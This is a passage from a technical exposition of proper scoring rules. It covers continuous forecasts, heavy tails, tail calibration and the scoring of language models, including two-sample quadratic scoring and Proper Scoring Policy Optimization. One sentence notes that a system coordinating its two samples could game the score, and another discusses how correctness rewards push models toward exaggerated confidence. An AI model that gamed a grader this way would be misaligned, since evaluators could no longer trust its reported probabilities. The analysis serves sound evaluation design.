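Other bounded rules have a similar problem. For a finite list of outcomes, Foster and Hart prove that the regret is at most M times the distance between belief and report, where M limits how far apart the penalty schedules of two reports can be. Two non-overlapping reports, each spread evenly over n outcomes, are only √(2/n) apart. But M can grow with the length of the list, so this bound alone does not show that incentives must fade.

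A different argument shows that, if penalties are bounded, the incentive to report some useful information must shrink toward zero as the list of outcomes gets longer. Suppose all penalties lie between 0 and B, and a forecaster considers 2ᵐ outcomes equally likely. The honest expected penalty is at most B. Now the forecaster learns which half of the outcomes contains the answer, then which half of that half, and so on, until one outcome is left after m steps. At each step, the average drop in the honest expected penalty equals the average regret from repeating the old report. The drops add up to at most B, so at least one of them is no larger than B/m, which approaches zero as m grows.

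With 2²⁰ outcomes (just over a million), there are 20 steps. Under the quadratic rule, the first is worth about one millionth and the last is worth 0.5. Under the spherical rule, the first is worth 0.0004 and the last 0.29. Under the logarithmic rule, every step is worth 0.693, so the total grows without limit as the list gets longer.

A designer can spread a bounded penalty more evenly by adding weighted questions about large groups of outcomes, such as whether the number is even. This rewards knowledge about those groups, but knowledge about some other, equally informative division will still improve the score very little.

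The logarithmic rule avoids fading incentives, but its penalties can be extreme. If an event happens, the penalty is 20.7 for a forecaster who gave it a probability of one in a billion, and infinite for one who gave it probability 0. No sponsor can collect an infinite payment, and a single such event can decide a contest.

Capping the penalty makes the rule improper. Suppose the cap is ln 100, or about 4.605, and a forecaster considers 1,000 outcomes equally likely. The honest report always receives the maximum penalty. If the forecaster instead claims to be certain of one of those outcomes, the penalty is 0 with probability 1/1,000 and 4.605 otherwise, so the average is lower, at about 4.601.

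A better option is to score forecasts against a reference distribution and set a minimum probability, admitting only beliefs that give each outcome at least a thousandth of its reference probability. No penalty can then exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and the rule remains strictly proper for admissible beliefs with a finite divergence from the reference. Forecasters whose true beliefs give any outcome less than this minimum have to misreport. Rewards are still unlimited, because the reference gives some outcomes extremely low probabilities and a forecaster may correctly predict one of them, so the sponsor risks having to make an enormous payment.

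If forecasters can usually narrow the answer down to a few outcomes, the quadratic rule is the safer choice, since it rewards the last few steps of narrowing well and heavily penalizes false certainty. If they can usually say only which large group contains the answer, the logarithmic rule gives them a much stronger reason to report that group, provided that the sponsor can afford the largest reward.

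## Choosing a rule for quantities on a continuous scale

Exact values on a continuous scale usually have probability 0, so the rules for scoring listed outcomes don't work there. Designers use two kinds of score instead. Density scores are based on how much probability the forecast puts near the outcome, while threshold scores are based on the probability that the quantity is at most x, for every x. Density scores fail when some exact value has a positive probability, and the best-known threshold score fails when very large values are too likely.

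### Scoring the density

A density f gives probability per unit of length, so the area under f over a range is the probability of that range. When the outcome is y, the logarithmic density score charges

−ln f(y).

If a forecaster believes the density g but reports f, the regret is ∫ g(x) ln(g(x)/f(x)) dx, the continuous form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The admissible class consists of distributions that have a density and give finite expected penalties.

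Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecast's expected penalty is finite for distributions with power-law tails. If the chance of exceeding x is x⁻ᵃ for every x above 1, the expected penalty is 1 + 1/a − ln a for every positive a.

Densities depend on the units and can exceed 1, so penalties also depend on the units and can be negative. A forecast that spreads a waiting time evenly over half an hour has a density of 1/30 per minute, or 2 per hour. The penalty is 3.40 in minutes and −0.69 in hours. Changing the units shifts every forecaster's penalty by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

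### When an exact value has positive probability

Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow's rainfall will be exactly 0 with probability 1/2, and otherwise follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm. This belief has no density, because no finite height over the point 0 encloses an area of 1/2. The forecaster can approximate it by putting half the probability in a narrow spike at 0, with width w and height 1/(2w). The expected penalty is then roughly ½ ln(2w) + 2.0.

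| Width of the spike | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| A thousandth of a millimetre | −1.1 |
| A millionth | −4.6 |
| A billionth | −8.0 |

Narrowing the spike always improves the score, without limit, so no report is best. A contest scored this way rewards whoever reports the narrowest spike. The quadratic and spherical rules fail in the same way when we apply them to densities.

Treating 0 as a separate outcome fixes this. On a dry day the penalty is minus the logarithm of the stated probability of 0, and on a wet day it is minus the logarithm of the density of the remaining probability. In the example, the honest report then has an expected penalty of 2.34, and every other report has a higher one. The general definition in Waghmare and Ziegel covers this case because it allows densities relative to a reference measure that gives extra weight to chosen points, but the designer has to know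 those points in advance.

Rounding creates such points. Statistical agencies publish unemployment rates to one decimal place, so a published rate can be 4.2 percent but not 4.2137 percent. Suppose a forecaster gives 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 percent probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Spreading each probability evenly over its rounding interval, which is 0.1 wide, gives an expected penalty of −1.26. Concentrating each probability in a spike 0.001 wide lowers the penalty to −5.87, and a spike a millionth wide lowers it to −12.78, though neither change adds any information about unemployment. The grader should instead add up the density from 4.15 to 4.25, treat the result as the probability of "4.2", and apply a rule for listed outcomes.

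### A density score that ignores the total area

Some models supply a density only up to an unknown constant factor, because computing the factor that makes the total area 1 would take too long. The Hyvärinen score does without it. For a single quantity, the penalty is

(ln f)″(y) + ½ ((ln f)′(y))²,

where the primes denote first and second derivatives. Multiplying f by a constant only shifts ln f up or down, which leaves both derivatives unchanged. The regret is half the average squared difference between the slopes of ln f and ln g, with the average taken under the belief g.

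The admissible class consists of positive, twice continuously differentiable densities with finite expected scores. For every belief g and report f in the class, g(x) (ln f)′(x) must also approach zero in both tails. Waghmare and Ziegel instead require the slope of ln f itself to approach zero in the tails. As written, that would exclude the normal distribution, because the slope of its log density grows without limit in magnitude.

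Machine learning researchers fit models by minimising this score, a method called score matching that helped make today's image generators possible. The score is a poor choice for grading forecasts with several separate peaks. Suppose a forecaster believes that a quantity is equally likely to come from a normal distribution centred on −5 or one centred on 5, both with standard deviation 1, but reports probabilities of 10 and 90 percent for the two. The slopes differ noticeably only between the peaks, where the quantity almost never falls. The regret is less than 0.00001, compared with 0.51 under the logarithmic score.

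### The continuous ranked probability score

Let F(x) be the reported probability that the quantity is at most x. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier penalty for the question "Is the quantity at most x?", added up over every x. If G is the forecaster's belief, the honest expected penalty is ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx and the regret is ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx. The rule is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean.

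Exact values with positive probability cause no difficulty. Suppose rainfall will be either 0 or 10 mm, with equal chances. An honest forecast has F equal to 1/2 between 0 and 10, so the penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 in either case. Someone who says a dry day is certain gets a penalty of 0 or 10, which averages 5.

The CRPS also equals

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and E denotes an average. This form, which makes the CRPS a kernel score, suits weather services, whose forecasts often consist of several runs of a model. If three runs give 8, 10 and 15 and the outcome is 12, the average distance to the outcome is 3 and the average distance between draws is 3.11, so the penalty is 1.44.

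Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS gives credit for near misses. But its penalties are in the units of the quantity, so a question about millions of dollars can outweigh one about degrees when a contest averages their scores. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a scaled version, by David Bolin and Jonas Wallin, that corrects for a related problem, which is that volatile quantities count more than stable ones.

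The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities at once, such as wind speeds at ten sites. Its penalty is

E‖X − y‖ᵝ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ᵝ,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance and β is a number between 0 and 2, usually 1. It is strictly proper for distributions under which ‖X‖ᵝ has a finite average. According to Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, several studies suggest that it responds too strongly to errors about the separate quantities. The variogram score, designed to focus on how the quantities move together, is not strictly proper.

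### How heavy tails break the CRPS

Suppose the forecaster believes that the quantity exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵃ, for every x above 1. A smaller a means a heavier tail. If we split the integral at the outcome, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* does, the penalty for the honest report is

∫₁ʸ (1 − x⁻ᵃ)² dx + ∫ᵧ^∞ x⁻²ᵃ dx.

The part below the outcome is always finite, but the part above it is finite only if a is more than 1/2. The expected penalty for an honest forecast is ∫₁^∞ x⁻ᵃ(1 − x⁻ᵃ) dx, which is finite only if a is more than 1, in which case it equals a/((a − 1)(2a − 1)). *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula for a similar family of forecasts that agrees with this result.

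| a | Honest penalty if the outcome is 10 | Honest expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.53 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 5.72 | 9.17 |
| 0.75 | 4.77 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | Infinite | Infinite |

When a is above 1/2 and at most 1, every actual penalty is finite, but an honest forecaster's expected penalty is infinite. The expected penalty for a dishonest report is also infinite, because it equals the expected penalty for the honest report plus the regret. The forecaster therefore has no reason to prefer the truth to a claim that the quantity is certainly 7. The infinite expectation would be hard to detect in data, because the average of any finite number of penalties is finite. With a = 0.75, the average penalty typically grows about tenfold each time the number of forecasts grows a thousandfold.

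When a is at most 1/2, an honest forecast receives an infinite penalty whatever the outcome. A forecaster who claims to be certain that the value is 7 always receives a smaller penalty, equal to the distance between 7 and the outcome. This is the continuous counterpart of Kelley and Neth's square-root example. The honest belief need not look strange. With a = 1/2, the median is 4 and the quantity has a 1% chance of exceeding 10,000.

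Lowering β in the energy score helps, because |X|ᵝ has a finite average whenever β is less than a. Setting β to 0.4 would work for a = 1/2, but no single β works for every tail.

### A weighted version for every distribution

A better repair is to give each threshold a weight w(x) and charge

S(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² w(x) dx.

This is the threshold-weighted CRPS. If the weights have a finite total W and every interval has positive weight, the rule is strictly proper for all countably additive distributions on the line, with no condition on their tails.

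The proof starts like the one for the quadratic rule with shrinking weights. The penalty never exceeds W, and for a forecaster with belief G the regret is

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² w(x) dx.

If F and G are different distributions, they differ at some threshold by some amount d. Both functions are continuous from the right, so they still differ by at least d/2 on a short interval to the right of that threshold. The interval has positive weight, so the regret is positive.

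We can also put the weights on individual thresholds instead of spreading them along a smooth curve. If we put them on all the rational thresholds, we get the earlier quadratic rule.

Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel explain the repair differently. Let v(x) be the total weight below x. The weighted score is the ordinary CRPS with every value x replaced by v(x), and it is strictly proper exactly when v gives different values to different outcomes. If the total weight is finite, v maps the whole line into a bounded range, where every distribution has a finite mean.

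For quantities that are never below 1, we could use the weight 1/x², which integrates to 1 over that range. The forecaster with a = 1/2 then expects a penalty of 0.17 for reporting honestly and 0.26 for claiming to be certain that the value is 7.

Extreme thresholds necessarily get little weight. With this weight, the thresholds above 1,000 have a combined weight of 0.001. *CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space* (2025) uses a normal curve centred on the threshold of interest, which falls off much faster. Thresholds more than five standard deviations above the centre hold less than a millionth of the total weight. The rule is still strictly proper, but errors at those thresholds barely affect the score.

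### Putting the emphasis on extremes

A proper scoring rule stops being proper if the grader applies it only to forecasts made before disasters, as people who care about disasters may want to do. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to winds above 100 km/h, and the grader scores only the days on which they occur. The forecaster then does best by reporting that such winds are certain, because false alarms are never scored. Researchers call this the forecaster's dilemma.

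Weighting thresholds avoids the problem, because every day still counts toward the score. If w is 0 below 100 and 1 above it, the score is proper, and *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) shows that its regret is zero only if the report and the belief agree about everything above 100. Disagreement about lighter winds adds no regret. But the total weight is infinite, so the trouble with heavy tails returns. A designer can avoid both defects by giving ordinary winds a small weight and dangerous winds a larger one, and letting the weight fall toward zero beyond the strongest winds that matter for decisions.

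### Why no proper rule can pin down the tail

Even a strictly proper rule gives only a weak incentive to get the extreme tail right. Taillardat and colleagues showed this for the weighted CRPS. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) extended the result to every proper rule with finite expected penalties.

Their proof uses a slight mixture. Let G be the belief, let F be a distribution with a heavier tail, and let M = (1 − λ)G + λF for some small λ. We write S(A, B) for the expected penalty of report A under belief B. Since the rule is proper, someone who believes M does at least as well by reporting M as by reporting G. An expected penalty under M is a weighted average of those under G and F, so

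(1 − λ) S(M, G) + λ S(M, F) ≤ (1 − λ) S(G, G) + λ S(G, F).

Propriety also means that S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Making that substitution and rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The left-hand side is the regret of someone who believes G but reports M. The bracket does not depend on λ, so the regret shrinks to zero as λ does. But for every positive λ, M has the heavy tail of F, because far enough out almost all of M's probability comes from F.

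For example, let G be the exponential distribution with mean 1, so a draw from G exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ. Let F be the distribution whose draws exceed x with probability 1/(1 + x)², and let λ = 0.001.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it under G | Chance under the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00674 | 0.00676 |
| 20 | 2 in a billion | 2 in a million |
| 100 | 4 in 10⁴⁴ | 1 in 10 million |

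The mixture makes a value above 20 about 1,100 times as likely as G does. Yet under the CRPS, someone who believes G and reports the mixture has a regret of only 0.000000026, while the expected penalty for reporting G is 0.5. Random variation would obscure this difference, since the expected difference in total penalty would equal one standard error only after about 30 million independent forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, the regret is less than 0.0002.

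This is consistent with strict propriety, because the regret is still positive. But it means that no proper rule can guarantee a minimum penalty for getting the tail wrong.

The logarithmic score can still penalize a tail that is too light. Suppose F exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x), so that its mean is infinite. Someone who believes the mixture but reports the exponential distribution receives a penalty of −ln e⁻ʸ = y when the outcome is y. Their expected penalty is therefore infinite, whereas reporting the mixture would make it finite. Someone who believes the exponential distribution but adds the heavy component to their report raises their expected penalty by at most 0.001. Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem excludes infinite expected penalties, so it does not conflict with this asymmetry.

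Asking only for the exponent a fails more completely, because no scoring function makes the true exponent the unique best answer. Suppose one did, and take two beliefs with different exponents. Under each belief, its own exponent must score strictly better than the other. As we move from one belief to the other by mixing them, the difference between the two expected penalties changes linearly from negative to positive, so the two answers tie at some mixture. But that mixture has the heavier of the two tails, so the exponent of that tail is the correct answer and should have scored strictly better. Brehmer and Strokorb prove the same for the largest possible value of a quantity. They also show that, under mild conditions, asking any finite number of additional well-behaved questions does not help.

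### Checking forecasts of extremes separately

An average penalty also doesn't show whether a forecast is too high or too low. In one of Taillardat and colleagues' examples, a forecaster who halves both the scale and the tail index of the true distribution has the same expected CRPS as one who multiplies both by about 1.6. The first forecast would leave a city underprepared for floods, and the second would lead it to overspend on flood protection.

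*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks that do show the direction. Both start from a high threshold t.

The occurrence ratio divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. If 1,000 forecasts each give a 2 percent chance of exceeding t and 30 outcomes exceed it, the ratio is 30/20 = 1.5, so the forecasts understate how often extremes happen.

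The severity check looks only at the outcomes above t and computes, for each one,

z = (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)).

The value z is the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and the outcome y. If F(t) is 0.98 and F(y) is 0.995, z is 0.75. For calibrated forecasts, the values of z should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, extreme events are more severe than the forecasts imply.

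Ordinary calibration tests can miss such failures. They check whether the values F(y) spread evenly between 0 and 1 over all outcomes. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster always spreads half the probability evenly over that range and, depending on a coin toss, spreads the other half evenly over either the range from −1 to 0 or the range from 1 to 2. The two errors cancel, so the forecaster passes the ordinary test exactly. But the average forecast probability of exceeding 0.9 is 30 percent, while the true probability is 10 percent, so the error shows up as an occurrence ratio of one third.

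Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who uses irrelevant information can predict the right number of extremes on average but badly underestimate their size. A forecaster who doubles the probability of every value above t passes the severity check but fails the occurrence check.

Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration does not make a forecast informative, so a sponsor should use the checks alongside a proper score rather than base payment on them. The checks also need enough outcomes above t. In the mixture example, only about two outcomes in a million exceed 20, so a check on a few thousand outcomes could not detect the heavy tail either.

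In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) applied these checks to forecasts of UK wind speeds. Simple statistical models, neural networks and generative models all failed them. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration during training made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but forecasts of ordinary winds worse. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) uses the same two checks to test AI forecasts of record-breaking heat.

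### What to report and how to score it

For an unbounded quantity, the most useful report is a distribution function that gives, for every x, the probability that the quantity is at most x, with separate probabilities for special values such as 0. The threshold-weighted CRPS with a finite total weight can grade any such report. If everyone agrees that the mean is finite, the ordinary CRPS is simpler and easier to explain. The logarithmic score is better when relative errors in small probabilities matter, provided the grader has dealt with rounding and special values.

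Many users need only a few quantiles. The 90 percent quantile, for example, is the value that the quantity has a 90 percent chance of not exceeding. For a reported quantile q at level α, the standard penalty is

(1{y ≤ q} − α)(q − y).

At the 90 percent level, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds q and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising q slightly reduces the penalty by 0.9 per unit if the outcome is above q and increases it by 0.1 per unit if the outcome is below. These effects balance when the chance of being above q is 10 percent, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their honest quantile. The penalty doesn't measure the rest of the distribution, so two forecasters who agree on the requested quantiles get the same score.

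This penalty has an infinite expected value if the mean is infinite, but this is easy to fix. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel note that we can replace q − y by v(q) − v(y) for an increasing function v. For positive quantities with power-law tails, v can be the logarithm, and a bounded, strictly increasing v works for every distribution. The forecaster with a = 1/2 can then report a median of 4, a 90 percent quantile of 100 and a 99 percent quantile of 10,000, and any other answers would have a higher expected penalty.

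If the size of a disaster matters as well as its probability, the sponsor can ask for a high quantile and the whole distribution beyond it. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) constructs a strictly proper score for this pair. Brehmer and Strokorb's result still applies to the far end of that distribution, so the sponsor should choose the quantile to match the risk that matters.

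In the mixture example, the exponential distribution and the mixture both have a 99 percent quantile of about 4.6. But the value that the quantity exceeds one time in a million is 13.8 under the exponential and 30.6 under the mixture. An engineer designing for that risk has to ask for that quantile explicitly. A score based on only a few thousand outcomes will provide very little evidence about whether the answer is accurate, so the engineer should also examine the reasoning behind it.

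## Scoring a language model's whole distribution over texts

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next and to an end marker that finishes the text. The probability that the model writes exactly a given text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each of the text's tokens in turn and then to the end marker. The model thus reports a distribution over all finite texts.

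We can list all finite texts, so the rules for listed outcomes apply to them, and the quadratic rule is strictly proper for every countably additive distribution over texts. But the quadratic and spherical rules are hard to compute because they need the squared probability of every text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens alone. The logarithmic rule needs only the probability of the text that occurred. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give this as the main reason why developers of language models rarely use any other rule.

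### Pre-training as a logarithmic score

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model to predict a huge collection of human texts. The penalty for each text is minus the logarithm of its probability, which is the sum of the logarithmic penalties for its tokens. Suppose the text is "It rained", and the model gives "It" a probability of 0.1, "rained" 0.2 and the end marker 0.5. The penalties are 2.303, 1.609 and 0.693, which add up to 4.605. The whole text has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, and its penalty, −ln 0.01, is also 4.605.

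The regret adds up in the same way. If p is the true distribution of texts and r is the model's, the regret is

Σ p(x) Σ p(z | x) ln(p(z | x)/r(z | x)),

where x runs over all possible beginnings of a text, p(x) is the probability that a text begins with x, and z runs over the tokens that could come next. The regret is zero only if the model's next-token probabilities are right after every beginning that can occur, and those probabilities determine the distribution over texts. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, describe pre-training in equivalent terms, as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human texts and the model.

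Scoring one token at a time also makes other rules practical, because the sum of squares then covers only the vocabulary. Shao and colleagues replaced the logarithmic penalty for each token with the quadratic or spherical one. The same argument shows that the best report is still the true distribution. They used these penalties to train translation and summarisation models, and to fine-tune the larger LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They found that changing only the penalty could substantially improve the generated text.

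The token-level quadratic rule differs from the quadratic rule for whole texts. If a text consists of 20 equally likely binary choices, learning the first choice in advance improves the expected score by about one millionth under the whole-text rule but by 0.5 under the token-level rule. Splitting the text into tokens therefore prevents much of the weakening of incentives that the quadratic rule shows on long lists of outcomes, but the total penalty can grow with the length of the text.

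Even when each token is scored separately, bounded rules give a somewhat weak incentive to report small probabilities accurately. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, the target distribution gives one option a probability of 0.901 and 99 others 0.001 each. A model that gives the first option a probability of 1 has infinite regret under the logarithmic rule, but only 0.0099 under the quadratic rule and 0.00005 under the spherical rule. They found that the small probabilities could have little effect on training with the bounded rules, so they added a logarithmic penalty for options whose predicted probability fell below the smallest probability in the target distribution.

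### Honest about which texts occur

The outcome in pre-training is a text, so an honest report matches how often people write each text. High probability means "typical, not correct" (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026), so the report does not measure how likely a claim is to be true.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe several ways in which the probability a model gives a text can differ from the probability that the text is true. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so a model can learn to describe bananas as green. The probability of one event can also be split between different wordings, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads".

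The purpose of a text can matter even more. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. If the training texts accurately record tosses, the model should write "heads" 60 percent of the time. But if they contain guesses by people who know the bias and want to be right, nearly all the guesses will be "heads", and the model should write "heads" nearly every time. Both models would be honest about their texts, but only the first model's probabilities would describe the coin.

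Opinions cause a similar problem. Wagner and Abend cite a survey in which about 10 percent of American adults said the Earth is flat. A model that matched those answers would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat, even though the model might have learned plenty of evidence against this.

Wagner and Abend conclude that a model should state the probability of an event in its answer, which the next section covers. They accept that the probabilities of texts can match those of events if the texts are complete and faithful reports, but for most questions nobody has such a collection of texts.

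### Probability that never reaches a finished text

The next-token probabilities always add up to 1, but the probabilities of the finished texts may not. Suppose a model stops at step t with probability 1/(t + 1)², if it has not stopped before. The probability that it is still writing after n steps is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) ... (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)),

which approaches one half. The model could stop at any step, yet half its probability goes to texts that never end.

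| Chance of stopping at step t | Still writing after 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | Never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 54.5% | 50.05% | 50% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Always 1% | 90.4% | 0.004% | 0% |

Researchers call a language model tight if the text it generates ends with probability 1. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give an exact test in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. Let sₜ be the probability that the model stops at step t, given that it has not stopped earlier. The model is tight exactly when some sₜ equals 1 or the sum of all the sₜ is infinite. A model whose stopping probability never falls below some positive number c is tight, because the chance that it is still writing after n steps is at most (1 − c)ⁿ.

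"A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models" also proves that every Transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight, meaning that the text it generates ends with probability 1. Most current language models are Transformers. The vectors from which a Transformer computes its next-token probabilities stay within a bounded region however long the text grows, so the probability of stopping at each step stays above some fixed positive number. Some older recurrent networks have no such bound, and one of the paper's examples finishes only about 70 percent of the time.

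In *When is a Language Process a Language Model?*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2024) derived a more general theorem by treating the end marker as a stopping time, a standard tool for studying random processes. But the only practical tests they drew from it were already known.

The guarantee for Transformers still allows very long texts. If the end marker's probability is always at least one in a million, the average text can be as long as a million tokens. The guarantee can also fail if the sampling software discards unlikely tokens, since it may discard the end marker.

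If real texts end, assigning probability to endless texts is always a mistake under the logarithmic rule. In the first row of the table, doubling every finished text's probability would make the probabilities add up to 1 and lower the penalty by ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever text occurred. The rescaled report therefore dominates the original.

Token spellings can waste probability in the same way. A model could write "cat" as one token or as "c" followed by "at", but graders usually score only the standard spelling. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the scored probabilities can then add up to less than 1, because models give some probability to every nonstandard spelling. The lost probability is typically small. If it totals 2 percent, conditioning the model on standard spellings lowers every penalty by about 0.02.

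The logarithmic rule is strictly proper only if the entropy is finite, which tightness does not guarantee. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes a model that writes only the letter "a", always stops, and still has infinite entropy. A floor on the stopping probability also keeps the entropy finite. With a floor of c and a vocabulary of V tokens, the average number of steps is at most 1/c, and each step adds at most ln(V + 1) to the entropy. The entropy is therefore at most ln(V + 1)/c, which is about 10,820 for a floor of 0.001 and 50,000 tokens.

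### Escaping probability and countable additivity

A model that loses half its probability can still be countably additive, although it resembles the fair lottery. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show that the next-token probabilities determine exactly one countably additive probability if the outcome space includes endless texts as well as finished ones. In the example, the finished texts have a total probability of one half and the endless ones have the other half.

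Countable additivity fails only if we remove the endless texts but keep the same probabilities for how texts begin. The event "the text has at least n tokens" then has a probability above one half for every n, although no finished text belongs to all these events, so the belief is only finitely additive. The next-token probabilities are therefore compatible with either kind of belief, depending on whether an endless text is a possible outcome. Kelley's repair of the fair lottery similarly added an outcome larger than every whole number.

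If the vocabulary has at least two tokens, there are uncountably many infinite texts. A strictly proper rule still exists for countably additive beliefs, because the possible finite beginnings of a text are countable and generate the events. We can apply the quadratic rule to the probability of each beginning and add up the scores, using positive weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

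### Scoring a model from two samples

Often a grader can sample answers from a model but can't calculate their probabilities. For example, if a model reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers, the probability of the answer "12" is a sum over every line of reasoning that leads to that answer.

Two samples are enough to score such a model with the quadratic rule. Draw two answers independently and calculate

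[first is right] + [second is right] − [the two agree],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and let a* be the right answer. Each of the first two brackets has an expected value of q(a*). The two answers agree with probability Σ q(a)², so the expected total is

2q(a*) − Σ q(a)²,

which is 1 minus the quadratic penalty. The grader never needs a list of possible answers.

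Suppose the model answers "12" with probability 0.6, "15" with probability 0.3 and "18" with probability 0.1, and "12" is right.

| The two answers | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.36 | 1 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.48 | 1 |
| Wrong and the same | 0.10 | −1 |
| Wrong and different | 0.06 | 0 |

The average score is 0.36 + 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.74. The formula also gives 2 × 0.6 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.74.

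The score from a single pair of answers has a standard deviation of about 0.63 here, so an average over 100 similar questions has a standard error of about 0.06. Drawing more answers and averaging over all pairs reduces the noise. The draws must be independent, because a system that could coordinate them would score better by giving its two most likely answers than by answering honestly.

No similar formula exists for the logarithmic rule, because the expected value of any score based on n samples is a polynomial in the answers' probabilities, and the logarithm is not a polynomial. For example, if the right answer never appears in 16 samples, the grader can't tell whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion, though the logarithmic penalties differ by almost 14.

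The method works best when answers are short. Two sampled essays will almost never match each other or a given text, so nearly every model would score 0.

### A language model without token probabilities

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CALM, a model that has to be scored from samples because it does not calculate token probabilities. CALM compresses four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers and predicts the next vector instead of the next token. A separate decoder turns each vector back into tokens.

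CALM was trained with the energy score, estimated at each step from 8 vectors drawn from the model and 100 drawn from a narrow distribution of vectors that represent the true tokens.

The size of the energy score depends on how the compression arranges texts in space, so it isn't a fair way to compare different models. The evaluation instead used the two-sample quadratic score on the next one, two, three and four tokens, and multiplied the geometric mean of the four results by 100. The true distribution maximises all four expected scores, so it also maximises their geometric mean if they are positive. Even a perfect model would score far below 100, because most texts have many plausible continuations.

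They checked this measure on ordinary language models, for which they could also calculate the logarithmic penalty. Across models and stages of training, the measure and the penalty had a correlation of −0.966, which is negative because better models have higher scores and lower penalties.

A CALM model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72 and an ordinary Transformer with 281 million scored 6.05, but the CALM model took 44 percent less computation to train and 34 percent less to run. The largest CALM model scored 8.53, against 8.98 for the largest Transformer, and again used less computation.

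### Proper Scoring Policy Optimization

After pre-training, developers often train models on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is q(a*), the probability that the model gives the right answer a*. This reward is the linear rule from the first section with its sign reversed, so it encourages exaggeration.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits this reward into two parts:

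q(a*) = ½ (2q(a*) − Σ q(a)²) + ½ Σ q(a)².

The first part is half the quadratic reward. The second is half the probability that two samples from the model match, and it rises whenever the model concentrates its probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

This difficulty arises only when a model can't tell some problems apart. Suppose 70 percent of the problems in such a group have answer A and the rest have answer B. Always answering A earns the highest average 0-or-1 reward, because it is right 70 percent of the time. An honest model, which answers A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, is right only 58 percent of the time. But a model that never answers B gets no rewarded examples from which to learn when B is right. A user who wants one answer from the honest model can draw several and take the most frequent, which is usually A.

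Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with the common method GRPO. After 150 steps, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems had risen from 38.8 to 51.4 percent. The chance that at least one of 16 samples was right stayed at 83.6 percent, and on a harder set it fell from 56.7 to 53.7 percent. So training had mostly made the model more consistent, without increasing the number of problems it could solve.

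Proper Scoring Policy Optimization, or PSPO, removes the reward for agreement. Each sampled answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the fraction of the other samples that match it. Suppose the five samples are A, B, B, B and C, and only A is right. A scores 1, each B scores −0.5 because two of the other four samples match it, and C scores 0.

Training methods such as GRPO then subtract the group's average reward to reduce noise. Fan shows that doing this directly brings back part of the reward for agreement, with a weight of 1/(G − 1) for G samples. PSPO corrects for this by using

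G/(G − 1) × (rᵢ − r̄) − G/(G − 2) × (mᵢ − m̄),

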